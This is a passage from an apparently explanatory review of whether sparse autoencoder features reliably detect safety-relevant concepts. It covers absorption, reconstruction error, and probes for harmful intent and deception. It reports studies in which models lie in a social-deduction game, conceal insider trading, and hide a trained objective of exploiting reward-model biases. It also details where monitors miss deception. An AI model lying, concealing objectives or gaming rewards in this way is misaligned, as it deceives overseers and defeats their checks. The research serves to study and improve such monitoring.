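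A higher L0 therefore nearly eliminates absorption, but at a cost. These are the results for three TopK SAEs with 65,000 features, where the absorption rate pools all words instead of averaging over letters:

| L0 | Absorption rate | Main feature fires when a narrower one does | Main feature's precision | Main feature's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 41% | 80% | 0.39 |
| 160 | 3% | 91% | 42% | 0.55 |
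| 640 | 0% | 99% | 16% | 0.19 |

At an L0 of 640, a letter's main feature fires on at least half the words starting with each of about nine different letters. If it didn't fire on a word, that would be better evidence that the word doesn't start with its letter, but it would constantly fire on words that start with other letters. None of the three SAEs has a single feature that is both precise and complete.

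A low absorption rate also does not guarantee good coverage. The ReLU SAEs in the same study had absorption rates of at most 7.8%. But in those with an L0 below about 50, the main features fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other feature took over the words they missed. Across SAEs, the absorption rate correlated strongly with the misses that another feature took over (0.95) but only weakly with misses overall (0.15). Someone who picked an SAE for its low absorption rate could still get a feature that misses most of its concept for a different reason.

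Zhang and colleagues also looked at why the main feature does not fire when a narrower one does. In TopK SAEs with k at 20, the main feature's encoder score was positive on 85% to 96% of the words where this happened, compared with 2% to 12% for a random feature. So the encoder usually did detect the letter, but other features scored higher. With k at 80 or more, the main feature's median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so allowing a few more active features would not have helped. Reading the encoder scores directly could have recovered some of the lost evidence.

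### Why an optimal dictionary cannot keep both features

The proof compares SAEs from one small family. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) concludes more generally that a dictionary no small change would improve cannot contain two features where one is active only when the other is.

For two features, such as a parent "dog" and a child "labrador", the condition uses the labrador feature's activity on each token minus its average activity, divided by that average. This value is −1 on tokens where the labrador feature is silent. If the feature fires at strength 1 on 5% of tokens, its average is 0.05, and the value on those tokens is (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19. The pair is stable only if minus the cosine similarity of the two features' directions lies between the lowest and highest values found on tokens where the dog feature is silent.

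- If labradors appeared independently of dogs, the values would run from −1 to 19. Every possible cosine similarity would pass.
- Since labradors appear only with dogs, the only value is −1. The cosine similarity would have to be exactly 1, which would make the two directions identical.
- After absorption, the dog feature fires only on dogs other than labradors. The labrador feature can now be active while the dog feature is silent, so the values run from −1 to 19 again.

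Splitting "dog" into one feature per breed also satisfies the condition. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". A larger dictionary does not solve the problem, because when a token activates two features, a spare feature pointing in the direction of that token's activation can fit it equally well with a lower sparsity penalty.

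An SAE trained on a layer of GPT-2 satisfied the pairwise condition on ordinary English web text, with no violations among about 14 million pairs of features. The same SAE violated the condition when Dorrell applied it to French and German Wikipedia and to code. For example, a feature for French loanwords rarely fires on English text, but on French Wikipedia it fired widely, including every time a grammatical feature for "as" or "like" did. Relationships between features depend on the text, so a feature's coverage on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

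The theory describes an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and ignores the encoder, which in a real SAE may be unable to produce the best activity levels. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a pair that meets it may still be unstable.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can also come from two overlapping features, not only from a parent and a child. They found that almost every absorbing feature also fired on words that do not activate the letter's main feature. About half the words that activated the absorbing features did not start with the letter. In one SAE, the S feature missed 682 words, and a feature for the fragment "st" fired in its place on 306 of them, but that feature also fires on "estanding".

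In other cases, the absorption is spread across many features. Many of them respond to one word and its translations, such as "home" and the Spanish "hogar". Each absorbs about 1% of the words that the letter's feature misses, and together they account for 50% to 71%. Closing such a gap would require tracking dozens of features.

### Tests beyond spelling

The main evidence for absorption concerns the first letters of words. Unlike a word's first letter, deception often depends on a whole conversation and on what the speaker knows. No test described here measured absorption in a feature for deception or any other safety-relevant concept.

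Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same incentive exists beyond spelling, wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". The measurement requires only labels and a probe, so it can also be used for concepts that don't involve letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to families of concepts in GPT-2.

Zhang and colleagues found mixed evidence in word meanings. Days of the week had their own features, but in 60% of cases these did not fit inside the feature for time. Other hierarchies held up better. Features for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media, meaning that the broader feature fired on at least 70% of the words that activated each narrower one. Among pairs like these, where the broader feature was still specific, 70% passed a test of whether the narrower concept was a kind of the broader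 one. But only about 13% of the narrower features had such a specific feature directly above them. The rest fell under features so broad that the pairing usually meant little.

In the most extensive test with meaningful concepts, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues trained several types of SAE on three vision models (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, 2026). They linked features into hierarchies by how often one fired when another did. This produced sensible groups, such as birds divided into types, with chickens divided further into roosters, hens and eggs.

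Grandien and colleagues then compared how strongly the linked features fired. If a picture shows a tennis racket, a feature for tennis should fire at least as strongly as the one for rackets, and the two should tend to rise together. In standard TopK SAEs, linked features often did neither. They call this soft absorption. Both features are active, but the broader one tends to respond more weakly when the narrower one responds more strongly. This resembles the partial absorption in the toy model and creates the same difficulty for thresholds. The pattern was similar for all three image models, which suggests that it comes from how SAEs are trained.

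Some of these mismatches may be legitimate. A model can be surer that a picture shows an egg than that the egg came from a chicken, so the narrower feature should sometimes be stronger. The method also understates complete absorption. It links two features only if the broader one usually fires when the narrower one does, so it misses pairs that never fire together.

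## What is left in the part of the activation the autoencoder does not reconstruct?

Splitting and absorption spread a concept over several features, but someone could still find it by examining the whole dictionary. A concept can also end up in the reconstruction error, which no feature describes.

### How large the error is

The usual measure of the error's size is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

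FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation over the test text. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than using x̄ as the reconstruction every time. Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet, which is an FVU of at most 0.35.

FVU is a ratio of squared lengths, which makes the error sound smaller than it is. At an FVU of 20%, the error is typically about 45% as long as the activation (measured from x̄), because √0.2 ≈ 0.45. At 35%, it is about 59% as long.

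### Why no feature can detect what is in it

The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ only from the features' activity levels. If two activations produce the same activity levels, they have the same reconstruction, and any difference between them is in the error.

In the three-colour SAE introduced at the start, the activations (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) both make only the red feature fire, at 1.8. The SAE reconstructs both as (1.8, 0), leaving errors of (0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, −0.5). If the second number in the activation encoded whether the model believed what it was saying, nobody could recover that even from all the features together, but a linear probe on the activation could read it.

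On real text, features may still correlate with what is in the error. For example, a feature for sales talk might fire often when the error contains some information about deception. That correlation would be useful statistical evidence, but finding it takes labelled examples of deception, and it might not hold on new kinds of input.

### The constant term in the scaling law

A natural response is to train a bigger SAE. Gao and colleagues measured how much this helps by training TopK SAEs of many sizes on a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They fitted this formula for the FVU of an SAE with n features, k of them active:

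L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. At k = 32, each doubling of n cuts it by about 11%, and at k = 128 by about 14%. The second term does not contain n, so no increase in dictionary size reduces it. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

| Features | FVU at k = 32 | FVU at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
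| 65,000 | 45% | 36% |
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained. The formula also holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions. But adding a constant term, which they had not been sure they would need, clearly improved their fits, both when they trained SAEs to convergence and when they fixed the compute budget. They tentatively suggest that activations contain other kinds of structure, in the extreme case unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly learn.

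The constant cannot be a strict limit. Gao and colleagues show in passing that an SAE with a separate feature for every possible activation would have an FVU of zero, though it would be useless for detecting a concept. The formula describes the SAEs that people can train, and it predicts a substantial error for those at any size.

The measured effect of this error on the model depends heavily on the metric. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common metric, which compares the damage from using the reconstructions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Almost any SAE scores well on this metric because setting a whole layer to zero is so destructive.

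### Linear and nonlinear error

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error, the part of the activation that an SAE doesn't reconstruct. They took 329 publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest.

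A weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, fitted to predict the squared length of the error, explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in most SAEs, though less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the token or the activation's length, did much worse in all but the earliest layers.

Multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix predicts part of the error vector. Depending on the SAE, this explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, with lower figures for larger dictionaries and higher L0. Since so much of the error can be predicted this way, the SAE is probably failing to learn whole regions of the activation space. Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that reconstructions are about 10% too short, so some of the error points along the activation. This doesn't explain all of it, because the predicted errors had a cosine similarity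 of only about 0.5 with the activation.

Engels and colleagues call the part that the matrix predicts linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In one SAE with 16,000 features the two were about equal. They compared dictionaries of different sizes in a middle layer of each Gemma model, at a fixed L0. As the dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Extending these trends to larger dictionaries splits the error into three parts:

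| Part of the error | How they estimate it | Expected effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Linear error that disappears as the dictionary grows | Shrinks |
| Remaining linear error | Linear error that the fitted trend never removes | Little change |
| Nonlinear error | Whatever the matrix cannot predict | Little change |

In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionary size increased, but there were too few SAEs to be confident of this. A higher L0 also reduced the nonlinear error.

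Several tests suggest that linear and nonlinear error differ. If a vector is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular features, a weighted sum of its entries should predict its squared length well. This prediction was almost perfect for the original activations, and noticeably worse for nonlinear error than for linear error. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and descriptions of its features were about five percentage points less accurate. These gaps are fairly small, so the nonlinear error may still contain some ordinary features.

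Adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to how much of the total error it restored.

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

error = features not yet learned + dense structure + introduced error

Dense structure is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of features, such as noise. Introduced error is the mistakes the SAE makes with features it has learned, such as giving them the wrong strength. One hypothesis is that unlearned features and dense structure make up most of the linear error, and introduced error makes up most of the nonlinear error.

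They tested this by treating an SAE's reconstructions, whose features are known, as if they were activations, and adding noise to imitate each source, dense structure and introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. The test did not work when they used random vectors in place of SAE features, so the explanation depends on how activations are structured.

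Because of introduced error, a concept can be in the error even if the dictionary has a feature for it. In the red-and-green activation, for example, interference pushed both colours' features to zero. In practice, a weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features, total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

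### Would a bigger dictionary fill the gap?

A larger dictionary can recover some of what the autoencoder does not reconstruct, namely the features missing from the smaller dictionary. A feature for a rare kind of misconduct by an AI system is most likely to be among them, so recovering them could be valuable for safety.

Training on more relevant text may also recover some of what the autoencoder misses. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and that a larger share of that error was nonlinear. It concludes that the general-purpose SAEs had left out linear structure that a dictionary could have represented.

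Neither remedy reduces the nonlinear error much. Large SAEs also tend to have high error on the same tokens as small ones. Engels and colleagues took pairs of SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and predicted the larger one's error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's error by a constant. The predictions were good, although they got worse as the difference in size increased. So if a small SAE reconstructs a suspicious transcript badly, a much larger one probably will too.

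SAEs may fail to reconstruct part of the activation because of the shape of the set of activations. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It also estimated how curved the set of activations is at each layer, and its intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally. An SAE adds up a few fixed directions, so it approximates each small region with a flat surface. If the activations lie on a curved surface, the error of this approximation grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from where the two surfaces touch.

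Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a constant term. At the six layers with more sizes, the constant was larger where curvature and intrinsic dimension were higher. Six layers are weak evidence, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and dimension they could set separately. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. On the others, intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest size, 4,096 features. Zaher and colleagues do not settle whether some error would remain in real models if an SAE had unlimited features.

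In Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction error rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle, dips, and then rises sharply at the end. Researchers often choose middle layers for safety work because abstract concepts tend to appear there. If other models have the same profile, these layers are also some of the hardest to reconstruct.

### Are the errors unusually damaging?

Two reconstruction errors of the same size can have very different effects on a model's output. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. The reconstructions changed the predictions several times as much as random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. This raised the concern that SAEs systematically lose the parts of an activation that the model relies on most.

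However, random vectors may be too weak a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a random direction mostly points where activations vary little. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it in a random direction, even when the random activations' overall statistics matched those of real ones. So an SAE error may have a large effect simply because it resembles a realistic change.

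The comparison had a flaw, which Heimersheim helped to identify. Moving from activation x towards activation y means adding a multiple of y − x, which subtracts part of x, so some of the effect comes from erasing what was already there. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two other activations, so that the direction does not depend on x. Heimersheim and Mendel have since added a note that they are less confident in their result about directions.

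Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment with the new baseline on about 2 million tokens. They confirmed that reconstructions do more damage than random vectors, but the damage was generally similar to that from the realistic changes. At layer 6, it was nearly the same for SAEs at every L0 they tried. The damage varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why.

Their result is the better guide, and it removes the reason to think that SAE errors are especially harmful, though it doesn't show that they are harmless. If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the difference between two real activations is a combination of real features. An error that affects the model about as much as such a difference could well contain meaningful information too, but we can't tell what that information is from the average effect on predictions.

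### Error nodes in circuit studies

Researchers who trace how a model reaches an answer have to account for the error, since leaving it out changes the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) represents the error separately. The paper uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a model component's output from its input. When the researchers replaced the components of an 18-layer model with their largest set of transcoders, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were very easy for it.

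To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the exact error at each layer and token and fix some other quantities at their values from the original run, so the outputs match the original run's exactly. In their graph of the computation, the nodes are the active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, and the edges show how much each node contributes to the next. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows which features an error influenced, but not what produced the error or what it represents.

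The corrected model also matches the original on only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is because the errors are different for every input. Even if a circuit explains one honest answer perfectly, the same features may not explain the next answer.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. Replacement is the share of complete paths from the input to the output that run only through features. Replacement is stricter because every step has to avoid the errors. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at each of three steps, about 51% (0.8³) of the influence on the output comes through paths that avoid errors.

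*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) computed both scores for 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both rose with conversation length. Features may explain more of longer conversations, which would help with monitoring them, but the rise could also be a side effect of how the scores treat input tokens. The researchers left the cause for future work.

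The influence of error nodes can be informative even when their content is unknown. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses their total and average influence, along with many other properties of the graph, as inputs to a classifier for detecting mistakes in a model's reasoning. A safety case could report the same two numbers, since heavy influence from error nodes would suggest that the features are missing much of the computation.

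The most direct evidence about what error nodes contain comes from *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary project report that examines how Gemma 2 2B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model should choose "go" rather than "goes" because "girls" is plural. Removing the errors from the main stream of activations damaged a circuit for this task far more than removing those from the model's individual components.

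The errors seem to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, even though this is a simple concept that the autoencoder might be expected to capture. When the researchers swapped in the errors from the other version of the sentence, the model's score for the other form of the verb rose. That increase would be hard to explain if later layers merely worked badly on activations with a piece missing. The researchers suggest that the errors contain intermediate steps of a computation that finishes in a later layer, but they have not shown this.

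### Does any of it concern safety?

Nobody has shown that the variance a typical SAE leaves unexplained has anything to do with deception or harm. Much of it could be noise, details of grammar or small errors in the strength of harmless features. An FVU of 35% does not mean the SAE has missed 35% of the concepts, let alone 35% of the dangerous ones.

Nobody has shown that the unreconstructed part is irrelevant, and a low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) would not show it. Suppose the activations have an average squared distance of 100 from their mean, and a concept adds a component of length 3 on one token in 10,000. If the SAE lost that component completely, its FVU would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An SAE could therefore lose a rare concept that is vital to a safety argument without a noticeable change in its FVU.

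The length of the error on a particular input limits how much of a concept the error can contain, but only loosely. With the same squared distance of 100, an FVU of 20% gives a typical error length of about 4.5. At that FVU, the error could contribute up to 4.5 to the concept's strength if it pointed entirely in the concept's direction, but only about 0.09 if it were spread evenly over the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

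*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports that the unreconstructed part can carry enough information to sustain harmful behaviour. This is some evidence that reconstruction errors matter for safety, so it is unwise to assume they are noise. It does not show how often an error hides a concept while the model is working normally.

If researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can test what the error contains about it by training the same kind of probe on the activation, the reconstruction and the error, then comparing the results. Some have done much the same with the reconstructions of harmful requests. If the probe does equally well on the activation and the reconstruction, little of what it uses is lost. If it does well on the error alone, the error contains some information about the concept, although the features may carry the same information. Without such a test, a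 claim that every relevant feature was inactive applies only to the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructed.

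## How much of a safety-relevant concept does one feature catch in tests?

Splitting, absorption and reconstruction error are all reasons to expect a single feature to miss part of its concept. Measuring how much it misses requires labelled examples, and researchers have run such tests on only a few safety-relevant concepts. The most thorough test covers harmful intent, where a user asks a model for help causing harm.

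### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, so a harmful request counted as harmful even when a jailbreak (wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) had worked.

The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 examples, drawn from one collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions, and held back 1,014 similar examples for validation. Another 3,850 examples from other collections served as an out-of-distribution test. To make the task harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it. The out-of-distribution examples used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that did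 not appear in training, so a detector had to recognise the intent of a request rather than its wrapping.

A linear probe on the layer 20 activations did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation examples and at least 0.999 out of distribution.

The best single feature did much worse than the linear probe and could not fit even the training examples, though several features together nearly could. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that about 20 features are needed, but in their detailed results five or more already close most of the gap. On out-of-distribution data, these small groups of features still did clearly worse than the linear probe. The researchers had expected them to do better than the probe, because a probe limited to a few features is less able to learn chance patterns in its training data.

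The public SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because their training data contained no replies from a chat model. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on real chat conversations. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases the best single feature performed nearly as well as the probe. Adding the study's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so not having seen such prompts probably does not explain the rest of the gap.

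AUROC is not the same as coverage, but the two are closely linked. Suppose a feature never fires on harmless prompts. Every harmful prompt that activates it then outranks all the harmless ones, and every harmful prompt that doesn't activate it ties with them, which counts as half. If the feature's coverage is r, this gives:

AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

A feature with an AUROC of 0.95 could therefore fail to activate on 10% of harmful prompts, and one with an AUROC of 0.8 could fail to activate on 40%.

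The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction, which combines every feature in the dictionary. It scored 0.0018 below the probe on the original activations on new but familiar examples, and 0.048 below it out of distribution. On the out-of-distribution test, the original probe misranked roughly one pair in 1,000, so the reconstruction probe misranked roughly one in 20. Fine-tuning on chat reduced this gap to 0.039. The reconstruction therefore lacks some of the information that identifies harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed this.

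In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was actually responding to question marks. It worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final tests. They note that this also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

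### Why the probe succeeded where the features failed

Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each would have its own feature or small cluster of features. They suggest several ways in which this could be wrong:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model. Even a perfect SAE would then have no small set of features for it. The category may also be fuzzy and depend on the values of whoever wrote the labels.
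- The model may use a few basic concepts that the SAE has failed to learn cleanly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions, so a probe has to approximate them with the features it has.
- Accidental patterns in the training examples may have features as good as those for the real signal, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real signal.

They guess that a mix of these explanations is correct. They acknowledge that the linear probe's success on unfamiliar jailbreaks is evidence against the labels simply being too fuzzy. The gain from fine-tuning suggests that part of the problem is how the SAE was trained, and the loss in the reconstruction is consistent with missing directions.

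These results don't settle whether the model has a single concept of harmful intent. The probe's direction could be that concept, or it could be a blend of dozens of others that happens to separate the two classes. The difference matters to anyone who wants a feature to track, because a better SAE might provide one if the current SAE has learned a real concept badly. If the concept exists only in the labels, there is no reason to expect any SAE to learn it.

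Partly because of these results, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. It still expects SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour in models.

### A wider range of tasks

Harmful intent could be an unusually bad case for SAEs. To test whether SAE probes help more generally, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Most of the tasks are unrelated to safety, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page.

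For each task, the researchers used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary probing methods. They then added SAE probes with 16 or 128 features to the options and picked again. If SAE probes were useful, the second pick should have done better on the test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the second pick was an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no overall gain when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

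Their results for individual features are more relevant to coverage. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues found the feature that did best alone, then looked at what it responds to:

| Task | What the best feature seems to respond to | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain "living room"? | Mentions of living rooms | 0.99 |
| Is the place in Italy? | Italian concepts, though its automatic label says researchers' names | 0.99 |
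| Did a language model write the text? | Full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 |
| Did the headline appear under President Obama? | Strings of numbers, often mathematical | 0.78 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | Ungrammatical text | 0.76 |

A single feature can do very well when the concept is a phrase or a country. The results in the middle of the table are less encouraging. The punctuation feature works because the machine-written texts in this collection are more likely to end with a full stop, and it would probably fail on texts without that quirk. Someone who picked it to track machine-written text could not have known this from its score of 0.82.

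The grammar feature has the lowest score, but labelling errors may have made that score too low. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of this data set. On these apparently mislabelled examples, the single feature was more accurate than the linear probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels. A feature's measured coverage therefore depends on the quality of the labels. Labels for deception are probably worse than labels for grammar, because they require a judgement about what the model believed.

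When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the "living room" feature's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64. If the feature never fired on sentences without the phrase, that would mean its coverage fell from 98% to 28%. The researchers then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did fire across several languages, so features differ in this respect, and a researcher can't tell from a label such as "mentions of living rooms" whether a feature will fire in other languages.

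Some evidence favours SAE probes for safety-relevant tasks. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting biology-related misuse when they used each feature's highest activity over the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 of their tasks, and the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining tokens too. They also mention work by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-relevant data, although those ordinary probes read only one token. That work used every feature in the dictionary, so it does not support relying on a single feature.

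### Misses on similar text

A feature's failure in French might be understandable, since its training did not ensure that it would work there. Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test is easier to pass, because its new passages closely resemble ones that already activate the feature. They motivate the test with the example of a "harmful request" feature. If it fires on all harmful requests, studying it shows how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on an arbitrary subset, studying it shows only how the model handles that subset.

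Sensitivity varied with the dictionary, but the tests did not include a harmful-request feature. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, the average feature fired on 92% to 94% of the new passages, compared with 85% to 87% in SAEs with a million features. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in all seven types of SAE tested with smaller dictionaries. At a fixed width, features were more sensitive in SAEs with a higher L0. Absorption would produce both trends, although the test doesn't identify the cause of any particular miss.

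Even 85% may be too favourable for a feature that tracks deception. The researchers shortened each example to the token that activated the feature and ten tokens on either side, then discarded features that no longer fired on at least 90% of their own shortened examples. This sensibly excluded features that might fail only for lack of context. But this filter and the requirement for enough examples together removed about half the features in the smaller Gemma Scope SAEs and 79% in the largest. Whether a statement is a lie often depends on something much earlier in the conversation, so a feature that tracked lying would be a likely candidate for removal.

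### Deception features while a model lies

*The Secret Agenda* uses a game of the same name to induce lies. The model plays the secret leader of a faction in a series of elections and wins if the other players elect it. They ask it directly which side it is on. Lying is against the rules, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

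The researchers looked at what happened inside Gemma 2 during these lies, using a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features. They had searched its labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". These are the features they name:

| Automatic label | During most of the lies |
|---|---|
| Deception and betrayal | Silent |
| Deception and manipulation | Silent |
| Falsehoods in political speech | Silent |
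| Misinformation in news contexts | Silent |
| Secrecy in interactions | Active |

There is no reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to fire on a lie in a game. It is more significant that the first three features did not fire, especially the political one, since the lies come in election speeches. The four features also failed to fire on some examples from an earlier experiment, in which a model acting as a stock trader concealed its use of inside information.

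The secrecy feature's apparent success may not come from detecting lies. The game involves hidden roles and secret loyalties, which could activate the feature even if the model told the truth. Testing it on honest answers in the same game would help show whether it responds to lying or to the secrecy in the game, and the researchers call for more control conditions.

They also tried to stop the lying in Llama 3.3 70B by adjusting more than 100 features, many with labels about deception. Turning any one of the deception features down as far as possible did not make the model honest. Suppressing three at once sometimes did, but left the model barely coherent. The same technique worked well on a feature for bananas, so the tool itself was functioning. The labels may be wrong, or the lying may depend on many features at once.

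This is weak evidence about how often deception features fail, because the work is preliminary, used between 2 and 30 trials per model, and does not report the share of lies on which each feature fired. But a handful of clear lies on which the features did not fire is enough to show that none of these four features captures all of deception.

The study had more success when it ignored the labels. It gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared average feature activity when a model made the trade and when it refused. The two groups were visibly separate, but the features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in structured data. These features may reflect what a reply is about. Making an illegal trade is also not in itself a lie.

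Whole dictionaries do better than the named features, but not better than activations. Smith and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Moustafa and colleagues found the two about equal in Gemma 2 27B. They trained one probe on the activations at a layer two thirds of the way through the model and another on all 131,072 features of an SAE at the same layer. Both learned from a general collection of lies and then faced four other kinds:

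| Kind of lie | AUROC, activations | AUROC, features | Recall, activations | Recall, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Giving a false answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying that it has dangerous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

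The probe caught 86% of the lies, but its AUROC was only 0.67, so it probably also flagged at least half of the honest answers. On the other three kinds of lie, both probes ranked answers at chance level or worse.

Together, though, the features still held most of the information a linear probe could use. When Moustafa and colleagues trained and tested new probes on the same kind of lie, using a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive, probes on the features scored between 0.61 and 0.92, within 0.03 of probes on the activations in every case. The study did not test single features, but if a probe that can use all 131,072 of them misses most lies of an unfamiliar kind, there is little reason to trust a single feature picked by its label.

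### Searching for a hidden objective

Features have had more success as clues. In a 2025 audit, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in reward models (models that score answers during training) while concealing that objective. They then tested auditing methods in a game where the auditors did not know the objective. Smith and colleagues are otherwise pessimistic about SAEs, but they consider this kind of exploratory work especially promising.

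A feature with very low coverage can still be useful to an auditor. Suppose a feature fires on only 5% of the replies that serve a hidden objective, and the auditor has 100 such replies. If the misses are independent, the chance that the feature fires at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. One revealing reply may be enough to suggest the objective, which the auditor can then confirm by other means. But if the feature doesn't fire on a particular reply, the odds that the objective is at work there fall by only about 5%. A successful audit therefore shows that a feature can help reveal a behaviour, but not that it covers every instance.

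A small follow-up experiment on a public copy of such a model compared feature activity across 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that confesses to it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were more active on average in the concealing replies, after a strict correction for the number of features tested. Two of the clearest respond to fairly ordinary habits, one to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and the other to praise for the user's question, which often comes before an evasion in these replies.

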